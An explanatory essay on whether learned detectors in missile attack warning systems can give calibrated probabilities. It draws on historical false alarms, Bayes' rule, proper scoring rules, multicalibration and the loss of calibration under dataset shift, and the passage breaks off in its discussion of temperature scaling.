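# Calibrated confidence in attack-warning detectors and how warning crews use it

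## How a missile warning is assessed and where a probability would enter

A missile attack warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that detects missile launches and determines whether any of them is an attack. The United States and Russia both run one. Its purpose is to give leaders and forces time to respond before the missiles arrive. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimates that an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 25 to 30 minutes to reach North America and a missile from a submarine takes 9 to 12. In that time, bombers can leave their bases, and a president can decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Missing an attack would lose that time, while a false alarm that nobody catches could start a nuclear war.

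Software processes sensor data before it reaches the warning crew. A detector is software that turns this data into a score for whether an event is a missile launch or an attack. Engineers can write the detector's rule by hand, or an algorithm can derive the rule from past examples, which makes it a learned detector. A learned detector can attach a probability to an alarm, such as a 90% probability that the event is a real attack. As far as the public record shows, US warning crews have for decades used words instead of such numbers, and those words mean something different from a probability.

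Much of that record is old. After a run of false alarms, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described the chain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*. Marsh modelled it five years later with conference counts from NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces, issued a more recent document, the instruction SI 534-16, in 2011 and released it with redactions in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. Hayes (2026) reviewed its 111 pages in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET is short for nuclear detonation) and cautioned that STRATCOM may have replaced it. On October 1, 2026, Albon (2026) reported in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the last two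 Defense Support Program satellites had been retired. STRATCOM still listed this infrared series, which began in 1970, among its sensors in 2011.

### From a hot plume to a conference call

When a missile rises from a silo in Russia, an infrared satellite detects the heat of its exhaust. The satellites in the 1980 system that Hart and Goldwater describe already compared this signal with the signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Marsh allows 30 seconds for a "quick look" report and another minute and a half for a fuller one that gives the probable launch point and direction of flight.

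In SI 534-16, STRATCOM divides the work that follows into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens US interests, using features such as its location and direction. Notification means sending the result to the command centers. Each has an "anomalous report rate", which operators can trade against performance, and Hayes quotes STRATCOM's admission that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". Three decades earlier, Hart and Goldwater had also pointed out that a system sensitive enough to miss no launch will pick up many events that are not launches, and they called the balance a continuing problem.

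STRATCOM strikes that balance differently for two kinds of warning. Missile warning for national leaders, which it calls strategic missile warning, must be "unambiguous". (The term "strategic warning", without "missile", has a separate meaning, here and below: notice that hostilities may be coming, probably from intelligence sources.) Theater warning, which covers shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a region, follows a doctrine of "assured" warning, because flight times are so short that commanders want the report at once and accept more false ones. Hayes points out that the same infrared satellites and ground station serve both users. The same data is therefore already judged by two standards of proof, which is a fair argument for a graded score, since each user could then act at a different point on the scale.

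Next, ground radars in places such as Greenland, Alaska and England should detect the missile itself a few minutes into its flight. Radars track a physical object while satellites detect heat, so a natural event that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Warning staff call this cross-check dual phenomenology. Marsh puts the second detection between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, depending on the trajectory. For an ICBM, that still leaves a president 14 to 21 minutes, on her figures, but for a submarine-launched missile it leaves at most three minutes and sometimes none.

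Hart and Goldwater describe the three conferences that people held at the time while the sensors worked. A missile display conference brought together the duty officers of four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command center and its alternate. If the NORAD commander found a possible threat, a threat assessment conference added senior officers such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

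Marsh's yearly figures for 1977 to 1983 total 17,796 routine missile display conferences, which dealt with matters such as harmless infrared events and sensor changes, and another 999 that evaluated a possible threat to North America. The yearly number of these evaluations rose from 43 to 255, which Marsh attributes to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening. There were six threat assessment conferences, and by 1985 nobody had ever called a missile attack conference. Hayes found no comparable public figures for later years.

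Four of the six threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and Hart and Goldwater give the cause of each. A radar on the US west coast reported a decaying rocket body as a launch. Someone fed simulated data into NORAD's live computer system, which then displayed a mass raid. The Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and one of them produced an unusual projection of the area under threat. Finally, a chip failed in a communications computer. The better-known false alarms of 1983 and 1995 arose in the Soviet and Russian systems. Marsh writes that in all six cases the sensor site had no launch on its display, which is hard to reconcile with a radar's own false report and with a volley of real missiles. The distinction matters because a computer fault needs a different remedy from a misreading of a real object.

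The chip failure of June 3, 1980, shows how the crews judged a warning. At about 2:26 in the morning, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The chip had been randomly replacing zeros with twos in the messages that NORAD sent out. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit the pattern of any plausible attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. A display reporting higher confidence would not have helped the crews, because they reached their judgment by checking the display against what they knew of the sensors and of Soviet planning.

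### What "high confidence" has meant

In Marsh's account, the NORAD commander must grade the assessment as high or low confidence. High confidence requires the ground stations to report confirmation by more than one family of sensors, so an infrared detection with no radar track gets low confidence, however clear the infrared signal. Marsh is not quite consistent about whether a low grade can lead to a missile attack conference. In one place she says the conference requires high confidence, and in another that the commander convenes it and reports either grade. She is clear that under launch-under-attack, the policy she attributes to the United States of the time, the president would fire ICBMs only on a high-confidence assessment, whereas low confidence would be enough under launch-on-warning.

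*Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) agrees with this account and adds two details. The operator of a coastal radar passed on "his or her confidence" in the validity of a report, so personal judgment entered the chain below the commander. No significant action followed until a second source had confirmed the satellite warning, except when a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

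*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), a timeline published by the disarmament group Global Zero, describes the grades differently. Early-warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence four minutes after a Russian launch. Medium or high is enough to notify the president and assemble the advisers. The ground radars that watch for ICBMs detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. On this timeline, a president could hear of a "high confidence" attack before those radars detected anything, which Marsh's rule would forbid. Blair does not give the criterion that separates medium from high. The rule may have changed between 1985 and 2019, or Marsh and Blair may be describing different moments in the same process. The public documents do not show which explanation is right. Marsh also assumes peacetime conditions when she discusses launch policies, and the rule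 for high confidence can change in a crisis.

The grades all follow from rules about sources and procedure. No one could have set them by counting how many high-confidence reports turned out to be attacks, because the record contains no attacks. A commander who reports high confidence is stating that certain checks came out a certain way. That report is useful, and it can be right or wrong about the checks, but it doesn't include a percentage. Replacing "high" with "95%" would therefore add a claim that was not part of the old system.

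### Error rates and Bayes' rule

A hypothetical detector has processed 100,010 events, ten of which were real attacks.

| | Detector declares an attack | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other events | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Total | 109 | 99,901 | 100,010 |

The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the detector declares, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of other events that the detector declares to be attacks, here 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%. A crew facing an alarm wants to know the predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are real. In this table it is 9 out of 109, or about 8%, so about eleven alarms in twelve are false. Readers often misinterpret a false alarm rate of 0.1% as meaning that only one alarm in a thousand is false.

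(Marsh calls the missed attack a Type I error and the false alarm a Type II error. Statisticians who start from the assumption that there is no attack use the labels the other way round.)

The gap between 0.1% and 8% comes from the base rate, the probability of attack before anyone counts the evidence of the present event. In the table it is about 1 in 10,000. Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the evidence, and its simplest form uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

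posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the attack is real than if it is not. For an alarm from this detector, it is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. The prior odds are 10 to 100,000, or 0.0001, so the posterior odds are 0.0001 × 900 = 0.09. Converting these odds into a probability gives 0.09 / 1.09, the same 8% as in the table. This is the posterior, the probability of attack after combining the base rate and the evidence. A detector that gives a score instead of a bare alarm has a likelihood ratio for each score, and the rest of the arithmetic is the same.

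If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the detector's hit rate, false alarm rate and likelihood ratio would stay the same, but the posterior would fall to about 0.09%, or fewer than one real attack per thousand alarms. Even the earlier assumption of ten attacks in a hundred thousand events was far too high. In Marsh's seven years of data, 999 conferences evaluated possible threats to North America, and none of the threats was an attack.

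The same arithmetic explains why dual phenomenology works so well, and why it depends on the sensors' errors being independent. Suppose a radar with the same likelihood ratio of 900 also raises an alarm. If its errors are unrelated to the satellite's, the odds rise from 0.09 to 81, and the probability from 8% to almost 99%. If both alarms come from one fault, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 8%.

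Marsh relied on that independence when she estimated how often two false alarms would coincide. She assumed that false alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, and calculated the probability that a second would follow within 27 minutes of the first, close enough for the two to overlap for the three minutes that a launch order then took. That probability is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, about 0.00005, or one such coincidence in roughly 19,500 years. She thought this overstated the risk, since some of the pairs would come from the same family of sensors. But the estimate depends on the sensors being independent, and the two computer incidents cast doubt on that assumption. The false data from the simulated raid and the faulty chip entered the warning chain after satellite and radar data had been combined. A fault at that point can make any number of sensors appear to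 agree. The chip's fault was exposed because the Strategic Air Command also received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD.

Outsiders cannot tell how large the real error rates are. For theater warning, STRATCOM defines a "false report" (a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria) and a "mission failure" (a qualifying missile event that the operator did not report), which closely resemble a false alarm and a miss. It scores performance on ten measures, but Hayes notes that all ten are blacked out in the released text.

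Under these definitions, "the probability" could refer to several things. A detector might estimate the probability that a hot spot is a missile, that a missile is heading for North America, or that the country is under attack. The president needs to know the last of these. The Soviet volley of March 1980 certainly consisted of missiles, but it was not an attack. There is plenty of evidence for the first kind of estimate. Hayes cites a figure of six to twenty missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the infrared data arrive, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. But there are no positive examples for estimating the probability of a nuclear attack. If a detector trained and tested on launches reports 90%, that figure could be justified for launches, yet a tired officer could still misread it as the probability of an attack.

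### Learned detectors in the public record

The US government has published little about learned detectors in missile warning, and the clearest claim about a system in use comes from a contractor. In *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system*, Oxford (2025) reported that on September 23, 2025, the Space Force accepted new software for FORGE, the ground system that processes data from the infrared satellites, for a warning squadron at Buckley. Matt McHugh, an executive at SciTec, which makes the software, described it as having "AI/ML throughout the stack" (ML is machine learning) and said it had dramatically raised the system's sensitivity, so that crews could detect more and stealthier threats. Greater sensitivity means fewer missed threats, but it also tends to increase false alarms unless discrimination improves as well, and McHugh gave no rates for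 either kind of error. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, describes FORGE more generally as a system that takes in several kinds of data and analyses them to give operators a better picture of events. Operational US missile warning therefore probably uses learned components, but whether any of them shows a crew a probability is not public.

In March 2026 Space Systems Command set out its intended uses of AI for the Space Force in three tiers: general tools, tools for particular professions and tools for particular missions. Edwards (2026), in *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making*, reports that the mission tier includes systems that help missile warning operators identify tracked threats, but not whether crews already use them. Bartley Stewart, the command's data and AI officer, said that AI speeds up decisions, lightens the mental load and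 increases confidence in the data, and that improving any of the three improves the decision. But more confidence improves a decision only if people had too little to begin with. On June 3, 1980, the warning data were false, and more confidence in them would have made a mistake more likely.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, report that STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress was the command's first with a section on AI in nuclear command and control. In it General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, called AI "central" to modernization, for processing data, sharing information and supporting decisions, and insisted that humans would keep the final say over nuclear use. The statement, as they report it, does not describe a detector. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI to fuse data from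 several sensors, reduce false positives and confirm threats faster, but they present this as something "we can assume" from official priorities and hints. In support, they cite a general survey by Darban, Webb and Pan of deep learning for anomalies in time series, for pattern recognition, and work by Kang, Zhang and Du on fault warnings in electricity grids, for sensor fusion. Neither paper gives an error rate for missile warning.

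A recent request to industry does ask for a numerical confidence score. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, with proposals due on September 24, 2026. The unit wants software that combines video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports to produce "confidence-scored alerts" for use by analysts, under human supervision or in automated workflows. The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and bidders should show that it is faster and more accurate than existing systems. The article mentions no requirement that alerts scored at 90% be right nine times in ten.

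## What it means for a detector's confidence to be calibrated

A detector is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the events it scores at 90%, nine in ten turn out to be real, and of all those it scores at 20%, one in five. Without this match, a higher score may still mean a more probable threat, but nobody can read the number as a probability. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the condition as follows, where f(X) is the score that the detector computes from the sensor data X, and Y = 1 means that the event is real:

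P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s, for every score s

The definition applies to groups of events, so no single alarm can satisfy or violate it. Silva Filho and colleagues quote an old explanation from the UK Met Office that an 80% forecast of rain isn't wrong if the day stays dry, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them. They also reprint a tally from 1920 of 123 rain forecasts. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts that gave a 40 to 49% chance, or 53%, so those forecasts were a little too low.

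### Scoring a hundred events

Suppose a detector estimates the probability that each of 100 hot spots is a missile launch, and analysts later establish which ones were. This invented example uses launches because there are no attacks to count. To keep the arithmetic short, the detector uses only four probability values.

| Score | Events | Launches | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% | 0 |
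| 30% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 16 | 80% | 10 points |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% | |

A reliability diagram plots the observed share on the vertical axis against the score on the horizontal axis. If a detector is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for 10% lies on the diagonal and the other three lie 10 percentage points below it, so the detector overstates the probability of a launch at every score above 10%.

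The expected calibration error summarizes the diagram in one number, the average gap weighted by the number of events. Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05, or five percentage points.

Most learned detectors produce scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so an analyst has to sort them into intervals, called bins, before counting. The choice of bins can change the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew a reliability diagram of 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger using nine, ten and eleven bins, and the three versions looked drastically different. They propose setting the bins from the data, by sorting the forecasts by score and merging neighbouring groups wherever the share of rainy days falls as the score rises. When they applied this to forecasts from the leading European weather model, all the scores between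 about 40% and 81% merged into one group, in which it rained 48% of the time, so in that small sample an 80% forecast gave no more reason to expect rain than a 45% forecast.

Other measures need no bins. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a launch and 0 for anything else. A launch scored at 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a false alarm scored at 90% costs 0.81. The twenty events at 90% therefore cost 16 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.40. The events at 10%, 30% and 60% cost 4.50, 3.40 and 2.60. The total is 13.90, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.139, where lower is better. (Some authors sum over both classes and get twice this figure.)

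The log score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the detector gave to what happened. A launch scored at 90% adds −ln(0.9) = 0.105 to the sum being averaged, and a false alarm scored at 90% adds −ln(0.1) = 2.303. The average over all 100 events is 0.448.

Both scores reward an accurate probability. If the true probability of a launch is q and the detector reports s, the expected Brier penalty is

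q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is smallest when s = q, so a developer gains nothing by reporting a higher or lower number. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and the log score has it too. The two scores differ over rare events. If one detector gave a real launch a probability of 1% and another gave it 0.01%, the Brier penalties would be 0.980 and 0.9998, almost the same, although the second detector put the chance a hundred times lower. The log penalties would be 4.6 and 9.2, and a probability of exactly zero would receive an infinite penalty. The log score's severity looks appropriate for attack warning, though a single event can then dominate the total.

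### What the Brier score is made of

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the score and the observed share, here 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.005. Murphy calls it "reliability", which confuses people because a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared gap between the observed share in each group and the overall share of 30%, here 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 0.076. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and equals 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.005 − 0.076 + 0.21 = 0.139, as before.

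*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) describes uncertainty as the variance of the outcomes and resolution as the part of that variance that the scores account for. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) adds that someone who always reports the base rate gets a Brier score equal to the uncertainty, so a detector is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. The invented detector meets this condition, with a resolution of 0.076 and a calibration error of 0.005.

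*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that the same split works for any strictly proper score. For the log score in the example, the split is 0.016 − 0.179 + 0.611 = 0.448. Murphy's version is exact only when the detector's confidence takes a few fixed values. For continuous confidence values, Dimitriadis and colleagues measure miscalibration by how much recalibration would improve the score. In the example, replacing 30%, 60% and 90% with 20%, 50% and 80% would lower the Brier score to 0.134 and leave the resolution unchanged.

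Brier scores from different problems are also not comparable, because the uncertainty term depends on how often the event occurs. For one set of solar-flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), a later work with almost the same title, the term is 0.211, which corresponds to flares in about 30% of cases. With ten attacks in 100,010 events, the base rate assumed earlier for a hypothetical attack detector, it is 0.0001. A contractor could therefore truthfully quote a Brier score of 0.0001 for a program that reported a zero probability of attack every time and missed all ten attacks.

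### What a calibrated score can still lack

A detector that gave all 100 hot spots a score of 30% would be perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero, since 30% of them were launches. But it would be useless to a crew because it would lack discrimination, the ability to separate launches from other events. Its Brier score would reflect this problem, at 0.21 rather than zero.

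Discrimination can also exist without calibration. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) takes the extreme case of a classifier that gives 0% to every real event and 100% to everything else. It has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible calibration error, and anyone who noticed could correct it by reversing the scale. Discrimination is harder to recover than calibration, which matters when a developer has to choose between them. Developers can generally repair calibration by fitting a correction to past events, but no correction can separate a launch from a forest fire once both have the same score.

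A classifier gives a probability to each possible label, and machine-learning researchers often use "confidence" to mean the highest of these probabilities, whether or not it belongs to the dangerous event. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches the chance that the top label is right, and they point out that the expected calibration error, as usually computed, checks only this. Under this definition, a detector that gives an event a 1% probability of being an attack has 99% confidence in "no attack".

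The difference is large when the dangerous event is rare. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 events a 1% probability of being a launch toward North America and gives another 100 events a 99% probability. Its confidence in the more likely label, launch or no launch, is 99% for all 10,100. If 51 of the low-scored events and 50 of the high-scored ones are such launches, the top label is right 9,949 + 50 = 9,999 times, which is exactly 99%. The detector has a confidence error of zero even though half of its 99% alarms are false. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the top-label definition as equivalent to full calibration when there are only two classes, but this two-class example shows that the equivalence does not hold in general. They acknowledge elsewhere that the two kinds of diagram differ even with two classes. A buyer who is offered a detector with a low calibration error should ask which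 version of the error the seller computed.

A probability also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose two consoles both display 50%. At one, the satellite and the radar have reported in full, and half of all past events with the same readings were launches. At the other, solar glare has blinded the satellite, the radar has not yet reported, and half of all events in that condition are launches. Both scores are calibrated. If both crews had to act at once, with the same consequences, the same action would have the highest expected value for both. But the crew with the blinded satellite has a reason to wait if it can, because the radar report will probably move its score close to 0% or 100%, while the other crew has no further reports to wait for.

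The number of past cases also matters. A simple rule from Laplace adds one imaginary launch and one imaginary non-launch to the record before calculating the share of launches. It gives 50% both for a record of 500 launches in 1,000 similar events and for no record at all. One more launch moves the first estimate to 50.05% and the second to 67%. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford paper on the US warning system, treats this as a central difficulty: the evidence may be so thin that the probabilities themselves are "fuzzy", and how much that should weigh in such a high-stakes decision is an open question.

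### Errors that cancel out

A detector's score can be calibrated on average but too high for some kinds of event and too low for others. Suppose 200 events receive a score of 80%, half of them apparent launches from land and half from submarines. If 95 of the land events and 65 of the submarine events are real, then 160 of the 200 are real and the score is calibrated overall. But it is 15 points too low for the land events and 15 points too high for the submarine events. Submarine launches also leave a president the least time for a second check.

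Sensors could differ in the same way. Space Operations Command's directive *SPACE WARNING SQUADRONS* (2022) lists seven ground radars and three satellite constellations. Some satellites are in geosynchronous orbit, and some sensors are in elongated orbits and view only part of the globe at a time. Each has its own blind spots and sources of false signals. A detector that fused their data could be overconfident on one sensor's data and underconfident on another's, yet look calibrated when all its scores are checked together.

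Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. The developer specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, and the scores must be calibrated within each one. They were concerned about fairness, since a bank could give every member of a poor community the community's average probability of repaying a loan. Those predictions are calibrated for the community, but they hurt the members who would certainly repay. A detector that gave every submarine event the average probability for submarine events would have the same fault, which the developer could fix by adding finer groups, such as submarine events under solar glare.

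The groups cannot be made arbitrarily fine. Once the outcomes are known, an auditor can always assemble a group of events that "should" have scored higher, such as all those that proved to be launches. Satisfying the auditor would take perfect foresight, because nobody could have picked out that group in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that a reasonably simple computation can identify from the data available at the time.

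Calibration within groups does not make error rates equal across them. In one example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Yet every dry day in the first city had a forecast of 80%, while every dry day in the second had a forecast of 20%. Similarly, if launches make up a larger share of events in one region than in another, a single alarm threshold can produce very different false alarm rates in the two regions, even with perfectly calibrated scores.

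The finer the groups, the more data a developer needs. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (2020) requires a large enough sample for every relevant combination of group and score interval. Five yes-or-no properties (submarine or not, glare or not, and so on) divide events into up to 32 types, which with ten score intervals makes up to 320 combinations. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the number of examples needed to bring the calibration error down to ε grows as 1/ε² if only the average matters, and as about 1/ε³ if the list of groups may grow as the target gets tighter. For an error of one percentage point, that is 10,000 examples against a million, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. With a fixed list of groups, the growth rate is again 1/ε², but the total can still be multiplied by the number of types.

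The Space Force cannot calculate how many launches to collect from these growth rates alone, but the rates do suggest which groups will go unchecked. Routine tests from well-known sites will quickly provide examples of their combinations, while a submarine launch from an unusual patrol area, seen by one sensor in poor conditions, may have no precedent.

### From a hot spot to an attack

So far, "real" has meant whatever the example needed. The events it could refer to are linked, because each is a special case of the one before. The signal may come from a real hot source and not from a fault in the equipment (H). The source may be a missile launch (M). The missile may be heading for North America (N). And its launch may be an attack (A). Leaving aside bombers and cruise missiles, an attack on North America requires all of the others, so the probability of attack given the evidence E is a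 product:

P(A | E) = P(H | E) × P(M | H, E) × P(N | M, E) × P(A | N, E)

Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.01. Multiplying the first two gives a 94% probability of a launch. Multiplying that by the third gives a 9.4% probability of a launch toward North America, and multiplying again by the fourth gives a 0.09% probability of an attack. Each of these three results could be calibrated for its own event.

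Past events illustrate most of the chain. In June 1980, a faulty chip generated false reports of missiles when there was no hot source. Space Operations Command notes that infrared satellites also detect wildfires and geologic activity, which are hot sources but not missiles. North Korea fired an ICBM on a Friday while General Lori Robinson commanded NORAD. Her statement, reprinted by Grant County Beat, said NORAD had detected and tracked the missile and judged it no danger to North America. That launch, like the Soviet volley of March 1980, was not an attack.

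Different organizations also work on different links. According to Space Operations Command's directive, its infrared satellites cannot by themselves give unambiguous warning of a strategic attack. Hayes writes that STRATCOM's 2011 instruction makes the NORAD commander responsible for assessing the event. P(A | N, E) is therefore largely a human judgment about another country's intentions, and infrared data have little bearing on it.

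If engineers build a separate detector for each link, the product of the calibrated scores may not be calibrated, so they have to test the product as well as each score. Suppose one detector gives every event a 50% probability of being a missile, and half of them are. A second detector gives some events a 90% probability of heading for North America if they are missiles, and that is correct. The product for those events is 45%. But if only a fifth of them are missiles, the true probability that one is a missile heading for North America is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%.

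The labels also depend more on judgment toward the end of the chain. Analysts can usually settle whether a hot spot was a launch, but two careful analysts could disagree about whether an event was a missile threat. STRATCOM defines a missile threat, in the passage that Hayes quotes, as any missile event that "could potentially threaten" North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, national security interests or allies. A detector trained on such labels would learn to predict how the staff classify events rather than to predict attacks.

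Disagreement of this kind affects calibration. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared two ways of adjusting models' confidence, using pictures and sentence pairs that dozens of people had labelled. One adjustment was fitted to a single label for each item, and the other to the full spread of opinion. Judged against that spread, the single-label method had the worse Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average gap was 0.003 for pictures, where people mostly agreed, and 0.079 for sentence pairs, where they often did not. The models were small and the work is a preprint, but the result is a reason to record dissent along with the verdict in a warning archive.

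### Can a one-off event have a probability?

One objection is that calibration can't apply to the probability of a nuclear attack on the United States. Calibration compares probabilities with frequencies, and such an attack has no frequency because it has never happened and might happen only once. If probability means long-run frequency, then "a 90% probability of attack" has no meaning, and no record could show it to be right or wrong.

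A follower of the statistician Leonard Savage would reply that probability measures a degree of belief. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* takes this position and applies it to attack, sensor signals and the decision to act. A belief of 20% means, roughly, that one would accept a bet at four to one against, which makes sense even if the event can occur only once. Calibration then applies to an analyst's whole record, so one in five of all the events the analyst ever gave 20%, however different, should have happened.

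Treating a detector's confidence as a person's degree of belief gives the number a meaning but provides only a weak check. Averaging an analyst's record across unrelated events can hide opposite errors, so an analyst with a fine record on missile tests could still be far off about nuclear attack. The rules of probability allow two officers looking at the same screen to put the chance of an attack at 1% and 90%, provided each officer's beliefs are consistent. A neural network's output is also not anyone's belief until a person adopts it.

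The other reply is that every event, including tomorrow's weather, is a one-off if described closely enough. The Met Office dealt with this by referring to days "when the weather conditions are like tomorrow's", which places tomorrow in a reference class, a set of similar cases whose outcomes are known. Hot spots and launches fit easily into such classes, so the reply works for most of the chain.

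The prior odds of an attack are hard to estimate from past alarms, because an alarm can belong to several classes and no rule determines which is the right one. The alarm of June 3, 1980, was one of the 999 evaluations of possible threats that Marsh counted for 1977 to 1983, and also one of the six threat assessment conferences. It also belongs to the class of alarms during a period of high tension between the superpowers. Narrower classes contain fewer cases. Neither of Marsh's counts includes an attack, so taken literally, they make the prior odds zero. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of zero whatever the sensors detect, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero, and a warning system that used this prior could never warn of an attack.

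Somebody therefore has to choose a probability above zero on grounds other than counting. The two replies can be combined, with reference classes supplying the probabilities for hot sources, launches and headings, and degrees of belief supplying the probability that a missile on its way to North America is an attack. The objection still holds in a narrower form. Data can support a claim of calibration for the launch part of a "90% attack" score, but the attack part is a judgment that no tally has tested. Showing a crew the two figures separately would at least let them see which one rests on data and which on judgment.

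## Why learned detectors lose calibration when conditions change

Data can support the launch part of a warning score only while new events resemble the old ones. If a detector's 90% scores were right nine times in ten during testing, that result covers only the satellites, seasons and missile types tested. Dataset shift is any difference between a detector's training and test data and the data it receives in use. In experiments on photographs, medical scans and satellite images, shift has usually made neural networks overconfident, because their accuracy fell much further than their confidence.

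### From logits to a percentage

A neural network that classifies images works in two stages, as Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, set out. A feature extractor turns the image into a list of numbers, and a classifier combines these into one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into percentages:

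p(class k) = e^(logit of class k) / (sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

A detector with three classes (launch, wildfire and solar glare) might give an event logits of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the detector gives the event a 93.6% probability of being a launch, 4.7% of being a wildfire and 1.7% of being glare. Any logits would produce positive figures that add up to 100%, so the figures have the form of probabilities whether or not they match observed frequencies.

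Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average log score on the training examples. If the event above was a launch, its penalty is −ln(0.936) = 0.066. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 would raise the launch probability to 99.7% and cut the penalty to 0.003. So once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can keep lowering the loss just by making the logits larger, which pushes the outputs toward 0 and 1.

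The log score is strictly proper, so it rewards an honest probability, but only for the events on which the developer computes it. A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, and on those examples a confidence near 100% is accurate. If the network is right about only 90% of new events, the same confidence is about ten points too high. Overfitting is probably not the full explanation, since Dogah cites a mathematical analysis in which Bai and colleagues found that excess parameters are not the only cause of overconfidence.

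Developers can limit a network's confidence during training. Label smoothing replaces each certain label with a slightly uncertain one. The setting that Roschewitz and colleagues used would label a launch in a two-class problem as 97.5% launch and 2.5% something else, so training would penalize confidence above 97.5%. Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels. Ni and colleagues point out that strong blending can make a network underconfident.

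### One temperature for every event

Concern about overconfidence in modern networks goes back largely to a 2017 paper by Chuan Guo and colleagues. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) recounts that Guo's group found that the networks of the time systematically assigned too much confidence to their wrong answers. The group also proposed temperature scaling, which is still the most common repair. The developer leaves the network unchanged and divides all its logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With T = 2, the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the launch probability drops from 93.6% to 73.6%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it. The order of the classes stays the same, so the detector's chosen label does not change.

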